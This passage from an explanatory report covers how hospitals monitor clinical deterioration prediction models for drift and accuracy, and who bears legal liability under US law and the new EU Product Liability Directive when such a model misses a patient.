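| Low (average 1%) | 1,200 | 12 | 24 |
| Medium (average 8%) | 240 | 19 | 19 |
| High (average 38%) | 80 | 30 | 18 |
| All | 1,520 | 61 | 61 |

Twice as many low-risk patients deteriorated as this model predicted, and far fewer high-risk patients did, even though the model looks perfect overall. Its line is too flat, which suggests that the model no longer separates high-risk from low-risk patients as well, or that staff are successfully treating the patients it flags. If every point were above the diagonal by a similar proportion, the likely cause would be a higher event rate.

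A **control chart** plots a measure over time, with limits that chance alone would rarely cross, usually three standard deviations from the average. The example hospital gets about 42 first alerts a week, so its limits are roughly 23 and 61. Another common signal, eight weeks in a row on the same side of the average, catches slower changes.

The hospital should chart the share of admissions with an alert as well as the number of alerts. If its admissions fell by 35% and its alerts rose by 43%, as patient numbers and alerts did in the COVID-19 study, it would get 60 alerts a week, just inside the limits. But the share of admissions with an alert would rise from 12% to 26%, far above its upper limit of about 18%.

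### How often to check and when to act

No regulator has set a schedule for these checks. The schedule below is a starting point for a hospital with about 18,000 admissions a year.

| Check | How often | What should trigger action | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data and number of scores | Daily, by software | An input outside its normal range for two days, or no scores for an hour | Compare several charts with the data the model received |
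| PSI for the main inputs and the score | Weekly | A value above every ordinary week in the silent run | Find the input that moved and ask what changed |
| Control chart of alerts | Weekly | A point outside the limits, or eight weeks on one side of the average | Check the inputs, then the mix of patients |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | Monthly, using the past three months | A confidence interval that excludes 1 | Draw the calibration plot |
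| Calibration, sensitivity and PPV, including subgroups | Quarterly, or yearly for small groups | Sensitivity below the committee's minimum, or the same error two quarters running | Read the charts of patients the model missed |

The hospital should also run every check after a known change, such as an upgrade to the patient record software, a new laboratory analyzer or a new ward.

A hospital needs to test a revalidation trigger against ordinary variation before relying on it. *SMART*, a proposed documentation format for clinical AI, includes an example plan that requires revalidation if prevalence shifts by more than 10% or the AUROC falls below 0.72. If the 10% is relative, the example hospital, with about 180 events a quarter, would cross the threshold by chance in roughly one of every six quarters. If it means 10 percentage points, a hospital with a 4% event rate would have to reach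 14% before the shift triggered revalidation.

The definition of the outcome must stay the same throughout monitoring. Dutta and colleagues note that an update to the Adult Sepsis Event definition is under consideration. If a hospital adopts it mid-year, its model's measured accuracy could rise or fall suddenly even though neither the model nor the patients had changed. The hospital should calculate its results under both definitions for at least one quarter.

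### Why successful treatment makes a model look worse

After launch, staff treat the patients the model flags, and some of those patients never deteriorate. In the example of 1,000 admissions, the model flags 24 of the 40 patients who are going to deteriorate. Suppose early treatment prevents deterioration in 8 of those 24 patients.

| | Without treatment in response to alerts | As recorded after launch |
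|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 24 of 120 | 16 of 120 |
| Patients missed | 16 | 16 |
| All who deteriorate | 40 | 32 |
| PPV | 20% | 13% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 50% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The model predicts deterioration just as well as before, and the hospital has prevented it in eight patients. But every measure in the table has worsened, and a committee that had set a minimum sensitivity of 55% would be considering whether to switch the model off.

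In simulations, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) found that the error can be much larger. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the PPV by about 65%. With sepsis, the bias can go in the opposite direction, because an alert may prompt the cultures and antibiotics that the definition of sepsis requires.

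Retraining on these records can be dangerous. Suppose the woman with pneumonia triggers an alert at noon, gets antibiotics and recovers on the ward. Her record now pairs worrying vital signs with a good outcome. Patients like her have a 20% risk if nobody responds, but their risk in the records is only 13%. If the threshold is 15%, a model retrained on those records would stop flagging them. They would then get early treatment only if someone noticed them without an alert, and the risk for the rest would return to 20%.

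### Ways to measure accuracy despite treatment

The most direct solution is to withhold a random share of alerts and track those patients' outcomes. Ansari and colleagues describe this as a perpetual or recurring randomized trial. It gives an unbiased measurement, but withholding alerts may put patients at risk once clinicians rely on them.

At the example hospital, withholding alerts for a random 5% of patients would do too much harm to justify the information gained. The lower threshold flags 2,190 patients a year, so about 110 of them would have their alerts withheld. About 22 of those would deteriorate without a response, and treatment after an alert would have prevented about 7 of those events. The hospital would learn the model's PPV only to within about 7 percentage points and its sensitivity to within about 16.

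Withholding alerts is easier to defend during a staggered rollout, when no one yet knows whether they help. The wards still waiting for alerts provide the same information, and the hospital does not have to take away a warning that staff already use. Once a hospital has good evidence that alerts help, it should need a strong reason and an ethics board's approval to withhold any.

Causal adjustment avoids withholding alerts by estimating how many events the extra treatment prevented. In the method that Ansari and colleagues propose, the hospital first estimates how much the treatment lowers the risk of deterioration, and then how many more patients receive it because of the alerts. If the treatment works equally well before and after launch, the calculation is simple:

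Events prevented = reduction in risk per treated patient × (share treated after launch − share treated before)

Suppose early treatment lowers a patient's risk by 20 percentage points, and alerts raise the share of patients who get it from 10% to 14%. The alerts then prevent 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.008 events per admission, or 8 per 1,000. Adding those 8 back to the 16 recorded events among flagged patients gives a PPV of 24 ÷ 120, or 20%, and a sensitivity of 24 ÷ 40, or 60%.

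The answer is accurate only if the estimate of the treatment's effect is accurate. If the true reduction is 10 points, the PPV is 17% and the sensitivity is 56%, but if it is 30 points, they are 23% and 64%. The effect is hard to estimate from hospital records because doctors treat sicker patients more, and no test can prove that the analyst has accounted for every difference between treated and untreated patients.

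The method worked well in simulations, but it does not fully suit deterioration models. It covers tools that make one prediction per patient, whereas many deterioration models produce a new score every few minutes. It also assumes the model affects care only through its alerts. That is untrue if doctors can see the scores on a patient list, or if nurses check less often on patients without an alert.

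Ansari and colleagues also explain why two simpler remedies are inadequate. Adding treatment as a model input can make the problem worse, because treated patients tend to be sicker and the model may assign them higher risk because they were treated. Tracking deaths instead of accuracy does not isolate the model's effect, since deaths can fall with the season or stay level because staff ignore accurate alerts.

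For most hospitals, chart review is more practical than causal adjustment. Each quarter, two clinicians could read the charts of 50 flagged patients and judge whether each was deteriorating when the alert came. An alert for a deteriorating patient would count as correct even if the patient recovered after treatment. The reviewers should read only the part of the chart from before the alert, because knowing that a patient recovered can sway their judgment. Even then, they may disagree. The hospital should also track the rate of deterioration among unflagged patients, because successful responses to alerts do not change it.

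### What to do when a check fails

| Response | When it fits | Who can usually do it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the data | An input is missing, late or in the wrong units | The hospital's IT staff | Earlier scores stay wrong, so wards need to be told |
| Move the threshold | The ranking is still good, but staff get too many or too few alerts | The committee, using recent scores | Fewer false alerts usually mean more missed patients |
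| Recalibrate | Predicted risks are consistently too high or too low | An analyst or the vendor | It does not improve the ranking |
| Retrain | The model no longer ranks patients well | The vendor or a large hospital's data scientists | It needs new testing and can learn from distorted records |
| Switch off | The model may be causing harm, or nobody can explain a serious fault | Anyone the hospital has authorized | Staff lose a warning they may depend on |

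The hospital should first rule out a data fault, because a model retrained to work around a wrong laboratory code would break again when someone corrected the code.

Recalibration adjusts each patient's predicted risk to match the current event rate. Suppose the event rate falls from 4% to 2%. The odds of an event fall from 0.04 ÷ 0.96 to 0.02 ÷ 0.98, so the analyst multiplies every patient's odds by the ratio of the new odds to the old, about 0.49. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25, which become 0.12, a risk of 11%. Patients stay in the same order, but if the alert threshold is a percentage, fewer of them will reach it, and the committee should decide whether it wants fewer alerts.

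Subasri and colleagues compared retraining schedules and found that updating the model when the software detected a shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. Their best results came from updating every 120 days on the previous 60 days of data. Training for too long caused the model to forget older patterns. They warn that other hospitals would need to find their own settings, and that retraining can create feedback loops. They report that updating raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving the model unchanged. That figure is probably a misprint, because the difference between random guessing and perfect prediction is only 0.5.

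A hospital should test a retrained model in a new silent run alongside the old model. If the FDA has cleared the model, its maker may need a new clearance unless a predetermined change control plan covers the update.

Switching the model off is the fastest response, and sometimes the right one. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts less than a month after its first COVID-19 admission, without waiting for a study of their accuracy. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, argues that before introducing a tool, hospitals should decide who has the authority to switch it off. The article separates three decisions: overriding the device at once, suspending it across a unit, and declaring it safe to use again. For a deterioration model, a charge nurse or the physician on call might make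 the decision to override, while the committee should declare the model safe again after seeing that the fault is gone.

Few hospitals have the resources to do all of this. A hospital with 60 events a year has about five a month. If it expects five and observes five, the 95% interval for the ratio of observed to expected events runs from about 0.4 to 2.4, so it could miss a doubling of the event rate. It can still check for missing data and count alerts, but for the rest it needs a vendor or a group of hospitals that pools results. Monitoring software is not the main obstacle. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites several general-purpose products, including one from Amazon. The hospital also needs an analyst who understands the model and clinicians with time to read charts. After December 28, 2026, when the federal disclosure rule ends, it will also need a contract that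 requires the vendor to report how the model is performing.

### The FDA's work on real-world performance

The FDA has spent more than a year asking how to monitor AI devices in use, but it has not yet set new requirements. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) observed that companies evaluate many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The FDA asked which measures, data sources and methods people already use, what prompts them to investigate a device further, and how they respond when performance declines. Comments closed on December 1, 2025. The document stated that it was neither draft nor final guidance and did not propose a policy change.

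The replies differed mainly over who should do the monitoring. Device makers wanted the FDA to rely on its existing quality management rules rather than create a new framework, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organizations, asked the agency in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) to concentrate on higher-risk devices and address the lack of resources at rural and safety-net hospitals, 24x7 reports. In its *Washington Download* (2025), AMIA, the association of health informatics specialists, called for continuous monitoring and for institutions to share data.

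The informatics association's proposal suits deterioration models best, because most hospitals have too few events to detect drift on their own. The makers' position has a practical weakness. A company can use its quality system to record complaints and test new versions, but it cannot know whether a hospital has changed its laboratory codes or which patients went to intensive care unless the hospital sends it the data.

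In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, in which it also asks about monitoring after sale (FDA, 2026). The paper does not directly address the deterioration models covered here, because they predict risks and do not generate text. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA aims to finalize, within 12 months, its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life cycle. That guidance has been a draft since January 2025.

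The most concrete step is a contract with ECRI to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices in real use. Schabacker described the contract at a conference on November 18, and ECRI (2026) formally announced it on December 3. ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build the framework, but at the conference Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of participating hospitals.

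ECRI has also extended its problem reporting network to AI. It asks clinicians and hospitals to report any incident in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error, investigates the reports and shares its findings with whoever submitted them. A network like this can reveal a fault that affects many hospitals, such as a bad software update. It is less likely to catch gradual drift, because a nurse whose patient collapses without an alert may have no reason to suspect the software. Voluntary reports also cannot be used to calculate how often a model fails, because nobody counts the patients for whom it worked.

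It is unclear whether the FDA's project will include models that the agency has never cleared, such as the Epic Deterioration Index. If the project covers only authorized devices, hospitals will have to monitor some of the most widely used models without it.

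## Who answers when a prediction is wrong

If a deterioration model misses a patient who then dies, the family in the US would most likely sue the hospital and the clinicians who treated the patient. Suing the model's developer successfully is harder. Lawyers have to infer this from cases about other software, because no US court appears to have issued a judgment on a deterioration model.

### A patient the model did not flag

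An 81-year-old man is on a ward two days after bowel surgery. At 10 p.m. he is breathing 22 times a minute, with an oxygen saturation of 95%, a pulse of 92 and a systolic blood pressure of 112. His NEWS is 4, so the hospital's rules require another set of measurements by 4 a.m. His systolic pressure is usually about 165, so 112 is a large fall, but neither NEWS nor the model accounts for this. The model alerts staff at a score of 60, and his score is 52. The nurse sees no alert, has a busy night and next measures his vital signs at 6 a.m., when he is in septic shock. He dies the next day.

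Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, teaches with a similar case. In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello explains that the family must prove that the defendant owed the patient a duty, that the defendant breached it (usually through negligence), that the patient was injured, and that the breach caused the injury.

**The nurse.** A clinician is negligent if their care falls below the standard of care. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a surgeons' society white paper, defines that standard as the skill and care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would provide in similar circumstances. The family's best evidence is the missed 4 a.m. check, which the hospital's rules required whether or not the model sent an alert. If the nurse had checked on time and found a NEWS of 4 again, the claim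 would be much weaker.

The nurse might reply that colleagues everywhere check less often when there is no alert, but that defense is getting weaker. Mello points to a 2024 restatement of malpractice law, an influential summary that courts may adopt. Under it, the standard is the care the profession regards as competent, and common practice can fall short of that.

**The hospital.** A hospital generally answers for the negligence of the nurses it employs. The family can also sue the hospital for its own mistakes, such as buying the model without testing it, failing to monitor it, or letting alerts replace routine observations. If the silent run showed that the model misses 16 of every 40 deteriorating patients and nobody told the nurses, the family has a good argument that the hospital failed to train them properly. Many physicians are not hospital employees, so whether the hospital answers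 for their mistakes depends on the state and the circumstances.

The family could claim that the developer's model had a defective design or inadequate warnings. Most states require proof of a reasonable, safer alternative design and of a foreseeable injury, according to *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024). An expert might propose a model that compares each patient's blood pressure with that patient's usual level. The family would then have to show that this alternative would have flagged the man without performing worse for other patients. The developer would answer that it had disclosed its own model's sensitivity and that the nurse made the decisions.

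### Why causation is hard to prove

Courts usually ask whether proper care would more likely than not have prevented the patient's death. Suppose a man dies after a nurse's delay pushes his treatment from 2 a.m. to 6 a.m., and experts agree that 45 of 100 patients like him survive if treated at 2 a.m. and 30 survive if treated at 6 a.m. The delay leads to 15 more deaths per 100 patients, but he would probably have died even if treated at 2 a.m., so his family could lose even if the nurse was plainly negligent.

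Some states instead compensate families for the lost chance of survival. Under one common formula, the family would receive 15% of the full damages, or $150,000 if those damages were $1 million.

To win a claim against the developer, the family must also show that a sound model would have alerted someone, that the person would have acted, and that the treatment would have worked. If each step is 75% likely and the steps are independent, the chance of all three is about 42%. Jurors do not have to multiply the probabilities, but a defense expert can present the calculation to them.

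The developer can also argue that the patient might have died even without its product. In Mello's teaching case, the model was more accurate than the risk calculator it replaced. If the calculator would have missed the patient too, it is hard to say that the model caused his death.

### Four variations on the case

| What happened | Claim against clinicians | Claim against the hospital | Claim against the developer |
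|---|---|---|---|
| An alert came at 1 a.m. and the nurse dismissed it | Failing to examine the man without a good reason | The nurse's negligence; sending more alerts than staff could answer | Weak, because the model worked, unless the alert was easy to overlook |
| A false alert led to treatment that harmed a patient | Treating without checking that the treatment was safe | A protocol that told staff to treat on the alert alone | Poor design, or no warning about patients who often trigger false alerts |
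| The data feed failed, but the screen still showed an old score | Skipping routine observations | Poor maintenance; no plan for downtime | A design that hid the failure |
| The hospital had raised the threshold from 60 to 72, and the man's score reached 66 | The same as in the original case | Raising the threshold without good reason or without telling staff | Weak, unless the developer recommended the change |

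A dismissed alert puts the nurse at the greatest legal risk. Emergency staff commonly disregard alerts, but a patient's lawyer can use a disregarded one to prove negligence, according to *Ignored red flags in ED missed sepsis claims*. The article advises clinicians who disagree with a sepsis alert to do more than click it closed, because they will need to show that they considered sepsis. At a PPV of 20%, four out of five alerts are false, so dismissing one can be good judgment, but without an examination or a note, nobody can tell whether it was.

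A false alert nearly led to harm at a Nevada hospital, Scientific American reported. A sepsis flag appeared for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told a colleague, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids. Hart objected because he saw that she had a dialysis catheter, and patients on dialysis often cannot clear extra fluid. If he had followed the instruction and the fluid had injured her, he could have cited the protocol to help explain his decision, but it might not have excused him. The hospital would have had to defend a protocol that put speed ahead of an examination.

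A family's claim against a developer is strongest when a data feed has failed, because the family can name a specific flaw and a cheap alternative, such as showing the time of the last reading.

In the threshold variation, the outcome may depend on whether the hospital kept scores that triggered no alert. In the earlier example of 1,000 admissions, raising the threshold increased missed patients from 16 to 24. Without the man's score, the family could show only a one-in-three chance that he was among the 8 whom the old threshold would have caught. A saved score of 66 would prove that he was. The hospital could still argue that the change was reasonable because it cut alerts from 120 to 45 and left staff more time for other patients, but it would need a dated record of who made the decision and why.

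### When FDA review protects the maker

Federal device law preempts, or overrides, state requirements that differ from the FDA's or add to them. How far this protects a device's maker depends mostly on how the device reached the market.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that 510(k) clearance did not block a patient's claims over a pacemaker part, because the FDA had only found the device substantially equivalent to an older one and had not set specific requirements for its design. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that full premarket approval, the route for most of the riskiest devices, did block a patient's claims. In that process, the FDA reviews the safety and effectiveness of the particular product, and the maker needs permission to change the design in ways that affect safety. A patient can still sue under state law if the maker broke the FDA's requirements.

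eCART and the Bayesian Health device have 510(k) clearance, which generally does not protect their makers from claims in state courts. Epic has even less protection for its Deterioration Index because the FDA has not authorized it, so there is no federal decision for a state claim to contradict.

A sepsis software maker could argue that the FDA's special controls on labeling for its device class preempt a claim about inadequate warnings. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the FDA's detailed labeling rules for tampons blocked such a claim. The argument would not protect the maker from a claim over a failed data feed, and preemption does not excuse a hospital or nurse who used the software carelessly.

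### What courts have decided so far

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software. They included conventional software, inside and outside health care, because AI had rarely appeared in legal decisions, according to Stanford Medicine. The review therefore helps explain how judges reason about software, but it is a poor guide to how often patients sue over AI.

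The closest case to one about a deterioration model is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, decided in Alabama in 2023. A heart screening program classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal", and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial, on the argument that they should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the license left final decisions to physicians.

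Other developers and hospitals have fared worse. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court allowed a claim that a confusing screen had misled physicians about what they had scheduled for a patient. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, the plaintiffs alleged that the hospital failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. They could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice because the software handled administrative functions. That distinction could matter when a data feed fails, since many states set extra requirements for malpractice claims, such as a sworn statement from a medical expert.

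Across the 51 decisions, Mello and Guha found that patients struggled when they could not identify a specific design defect. Patients had to show how and why the software was wrong, not just that it was, which is hard to do with a model that has 97 inputs.

Capozzola and Terrence describe a sepsis case, involving no predictive model, in which an Arkansas judge found both the nursing staff and the attending physician negligent after a nurse failed to classify a patient's symptoms as a "Code Sepsis". In what appears to be the same case, *Millerd v. United States*, the court awarded about $1.05 million and later added $1 million, according to the Professional Negligence Law Reporter. If a hospital replaces manual sepsis screening with software, a family could still argue that a competent nurse would have screened the patient.

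Two developments in 2025 make it somewhat harder for companies to avoid responsibility. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app's design proceed, although some earlier courts had held that software is not a product. California also passed AB 316, which since January 2026 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation or blame someone else, so neither development would decide the case of the man on the ward.

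### How jurors judge clinicians who disagree with AI

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues showed more than 1,300 members of the public two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed lung cancer. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions, including one without AI (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

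*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when the AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had not, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Fewer sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the problem, or when they were told the AI's error rate.

These results suggest that a nurse who dismisses a correct alert will look worse to a jury than one who never received an alert, even if both gave the same care. They also suggest that the hospital should keep a record of the alerts' PPV for each period, because a juror who learns that four out of five alerts were false that month may judge the nurse less harshly.

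A second experiment with 282 participants, reported in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, tested a way to reduce the risk. Some participants read about a radiologist who looked at a scan once, after the AI had flagged it. The others read about one who looked before seeing the AI's result and again afterward. Both radiologists wrongly found no bleed. Almost 75% of participants in the first group thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% in the second.

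If the two groups were equal in size, the margin of error on that 22-point gap is about 11 points, so the effect is probably real but could be much smaller. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* compares the 53% with 56% when no AI was involved. That comparison is weaker because the researchers randomized people only between the two AI versions.

On a ward, the equivalent of a second look would be for a nurse to record an assessment before seeing the score and examine the patient again after an alert. Nobody has tested whether jurors would give a nurse the same credit. The participants read short cases about scans, without hearing witnesses or deliberating as a real jury does.

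### Disclaimers and indemnity clauses

A vendor's disclaimer limits what the vendor promises, often by stating that clinicians make the final decision. Patients do not sign the contract that contains the disclaimer, so it does not normally waive their rights. But the license in *Sampson* helped the developer avoid the negligence claim by showing that the decision was the clinicians' to make.

An indemnity clause determines who reimburses whom after a claim. Mello and Guha suggest that developers pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals pay for poor deployment or misuse. Suppose the hospital settles with the man's family for $1 million and asks the developer to pay under such a clause. The developer would reply that its model has a sensitivity of 60%, so a missed patient is expected performance, not an error.

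The contract therefore has to define an error. The definition could include a score that differs from the tested version's score on the same data, an alert the software failed to send, and a quarter in which sensitivity fell below an agreed minimum. Even with those terms, the developer would probably not pay in this man's case, but the hospital would know that before buying and could insure itself accordingly.

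A vendor's promise to pay also doesn't help if the vendor can't afford to keep it, so Mello and Guha recommend requiring a minimum level of insurance. Hospitals should check for clauses that make them cover the vendor's losses. In 2024, Mello and Guha thought hospitals had the stronger bargaining position because so many developers wanted their business. That is less true of a hospital whose model comes with its record software.

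### Do clinicians carry too much of the risk?

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, says physicians, developers and health care organizations each have distinct responsibilities. It set these out in a framework published in October 2026, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, notes that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses.

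In November the association went further and called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the association also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and hospitals to be responsible for harm from products they require staff to use. The proposal for hospitals fits deterioration alerts well, since ward nurses and physicians can rarely opt out of them.

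Its best argument is that physicians often cannot check the data behind a recommendation, which may include an incomplete set of lab results. Research supports the wider complaint about blame. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes how physicians can also face claims both for following bad advice and for ignoring good advice.

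But a shield for physicians could leave patients with nobody to sue. In *Sampson*, the negligence claim against the developer failed and the claim against the physicians survived. If a shield had protected the physicians and developers' liability had stayed the same, the family might have lost both claims. A shield would also give physicians less reason to examine a patient whom the model did not flag. Nurses receive many of these alerts, and it is unclear whether a shield would cover them.

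The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline physicians, advised in 2024 that physicians who use AI remain responsible for the care they give. It said they should be able to explain why they followed or rejected the AI's advice.

Hospitals generally want developers to monitor their own systems, because buyers have trouble finding flaws in an opaque model. For now, hospitals carry much of the risk. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, said that health care providers are the liable party in most states and that Utah was considering shared liability. That discussion mainly concerns AI that acts with little supervision, such as a system that renews prescriptions, and may not apply to software that only alerts a nurse.

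Device makers have focused on regulation, and their trade group, AdvaMed, opposes monitoring duties that ignore a product's actual risk. Martin Hilbert, a scholar at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts increasingly hold companies responsible for what their AI systems do. The medical software cases are more mixed. Mello and Guha expect developers' liability to vary with the contract and the state, a view that fits *Sampson* and *Lowe* better.

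Liability could eventually push hospitals toward these models as well. Mello and Guha note that failing to adopt a useful tool might one day count as harmful. But the trial evidence for deterioration models is still too mixed for a hospital to be considered negligent for relying on NEWS.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European patients will soon find it easier to bring claims against manufacturers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explicitly treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for injuries caused by defects, without requiring proof of negligence. It covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from December 9. The old directive continues to apply to earlier products, though a substantial modification could bring one under the new rules.

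Suppose the man had died in a European hospital that used a model first sold in 2027. His family must still prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules help:

- **Purpose.** When a product exists to prevent harm, a court must consider any failure to do so in deciding whether the product is defective. A deterioration alert seems to fit that description.
- **Evidence.** If the family presents a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the product is defective.
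- **Complexity.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the maker can try to rebut the presumption.
- **Shared fault.** The maker's liability to the family does not shrink because the nurse also missed a check.
- **Contracts.** A disclaimer cannot limit what the maker owes the patient.

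The maker still has a good defense, because a court must also consider the product's labeling, and buyers can see from a stated sensitivity of 60% that they should expect misses. No court has yet decided how much safety patients can expect from software known to miss two in five patients who deteriorate.

The directive also affects liability for drift. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses that defense if the defect was caused by an update within its control, or by its failure to provide a safety update that was within its control. A vendor could therefore be liable if it can update its model but lets it become dangerously inaccurate.

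A hospital can become a manufacturer by building a model for its own use or by substantially modifying a purchased one without the maker's consent. It can be liable for a model it built only if it used the model "in the course of a commercial activity", which a public hospital might dispute. National law still governs claims that staff were negligent.

The directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are behind. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting it, and five countries, including Spain, had made no visible progress, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Patients generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it into law. Germany's new act will abolish the cap on damages and cover AI decision support, according to the law firm Pinsent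 Masons.

### Why missed predictions rarely become incident reports

US device makers must report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the maker must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

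Within 10 working days, hospitals must report a death to both the FDA and the maker, and a serious injury to the maker. They may report other malfunctions voluntarily. Federal law generally prevents a hospital's mandatory reports from being used as evidence in private lawsuits, unless the hospital knew that the information was false.

"Contributed" is a broad term that includes poor design and user error, so the man's death could be reportable. But someone would first have to suspect the software, and sepsis after major surgery already seems to explain the death.

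It is also unclear whether a miss is a malfunction, meaning a failure to perform as specified or intended. A model with a stated sensitivity of 60% performs as specified when it misses 40% of deteriorating patients. At the lower threshold, the model misses about 292 such patients a year at the example hospital, and investigating each miss as a possible device report would mean more than five investigations a week. Vendors who do not consider their software a device may report nothing.

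The public record therefore depends partly on chance. The alert for the dialysis patient in Nevada, described in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374*, became known because a nurse told the story.

A hospital can improve its own reporting by automatically reviewing every unexpected death and emergency transfer where the model sent no alert in the preceding 24 hours, instead of asking staff whether the software failed. Most of these reviews will find an ordinary miss, but a cluster of misses on one ward could reveal a failed data feed.

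### The logs an investigation needs

Mello advises hospitals to document a model's inputs, outputs and versions, and clinicians' reasons for accepting or rejecting its recommendations. For the man on the ward, investigators would need these records:

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Did the model have his latest data? | Each input, with the time staff measured it and the time it reached the model |
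| How high did his score go? | Every score, including those below the threshold, with the model version |
| Should an alert have gone out? | The threshold that night, and who last changed it, when and why |
| Did anyone receive an alert? | The times when the system sent, delivered and displayed it, and to whom |
| What did staff do? | Their observations, calls and treatments, and the reason for any dismissal |
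| What had the hospital told staff? | Training records, known limits and notices of downtime |

The time each input was measured and the time it was entered both matter, because nurses enter some readings late. The hospital should also keep the old model version in working order, or require the vendor to do so, so that an expert can run the man's data through it again. If a later version flagged him, that would not show that the version in use that night could have done so.

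The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short to cover the time a patient has to sue. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a patient generally has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is responsible, but no more than 10 years after the product reached the market. US deadlines vary by state and are often longer for children. A hospital should keep logs for as long as the longest deadline that could apply, and stop any automatic deletion as soon as it learns of a serious event.
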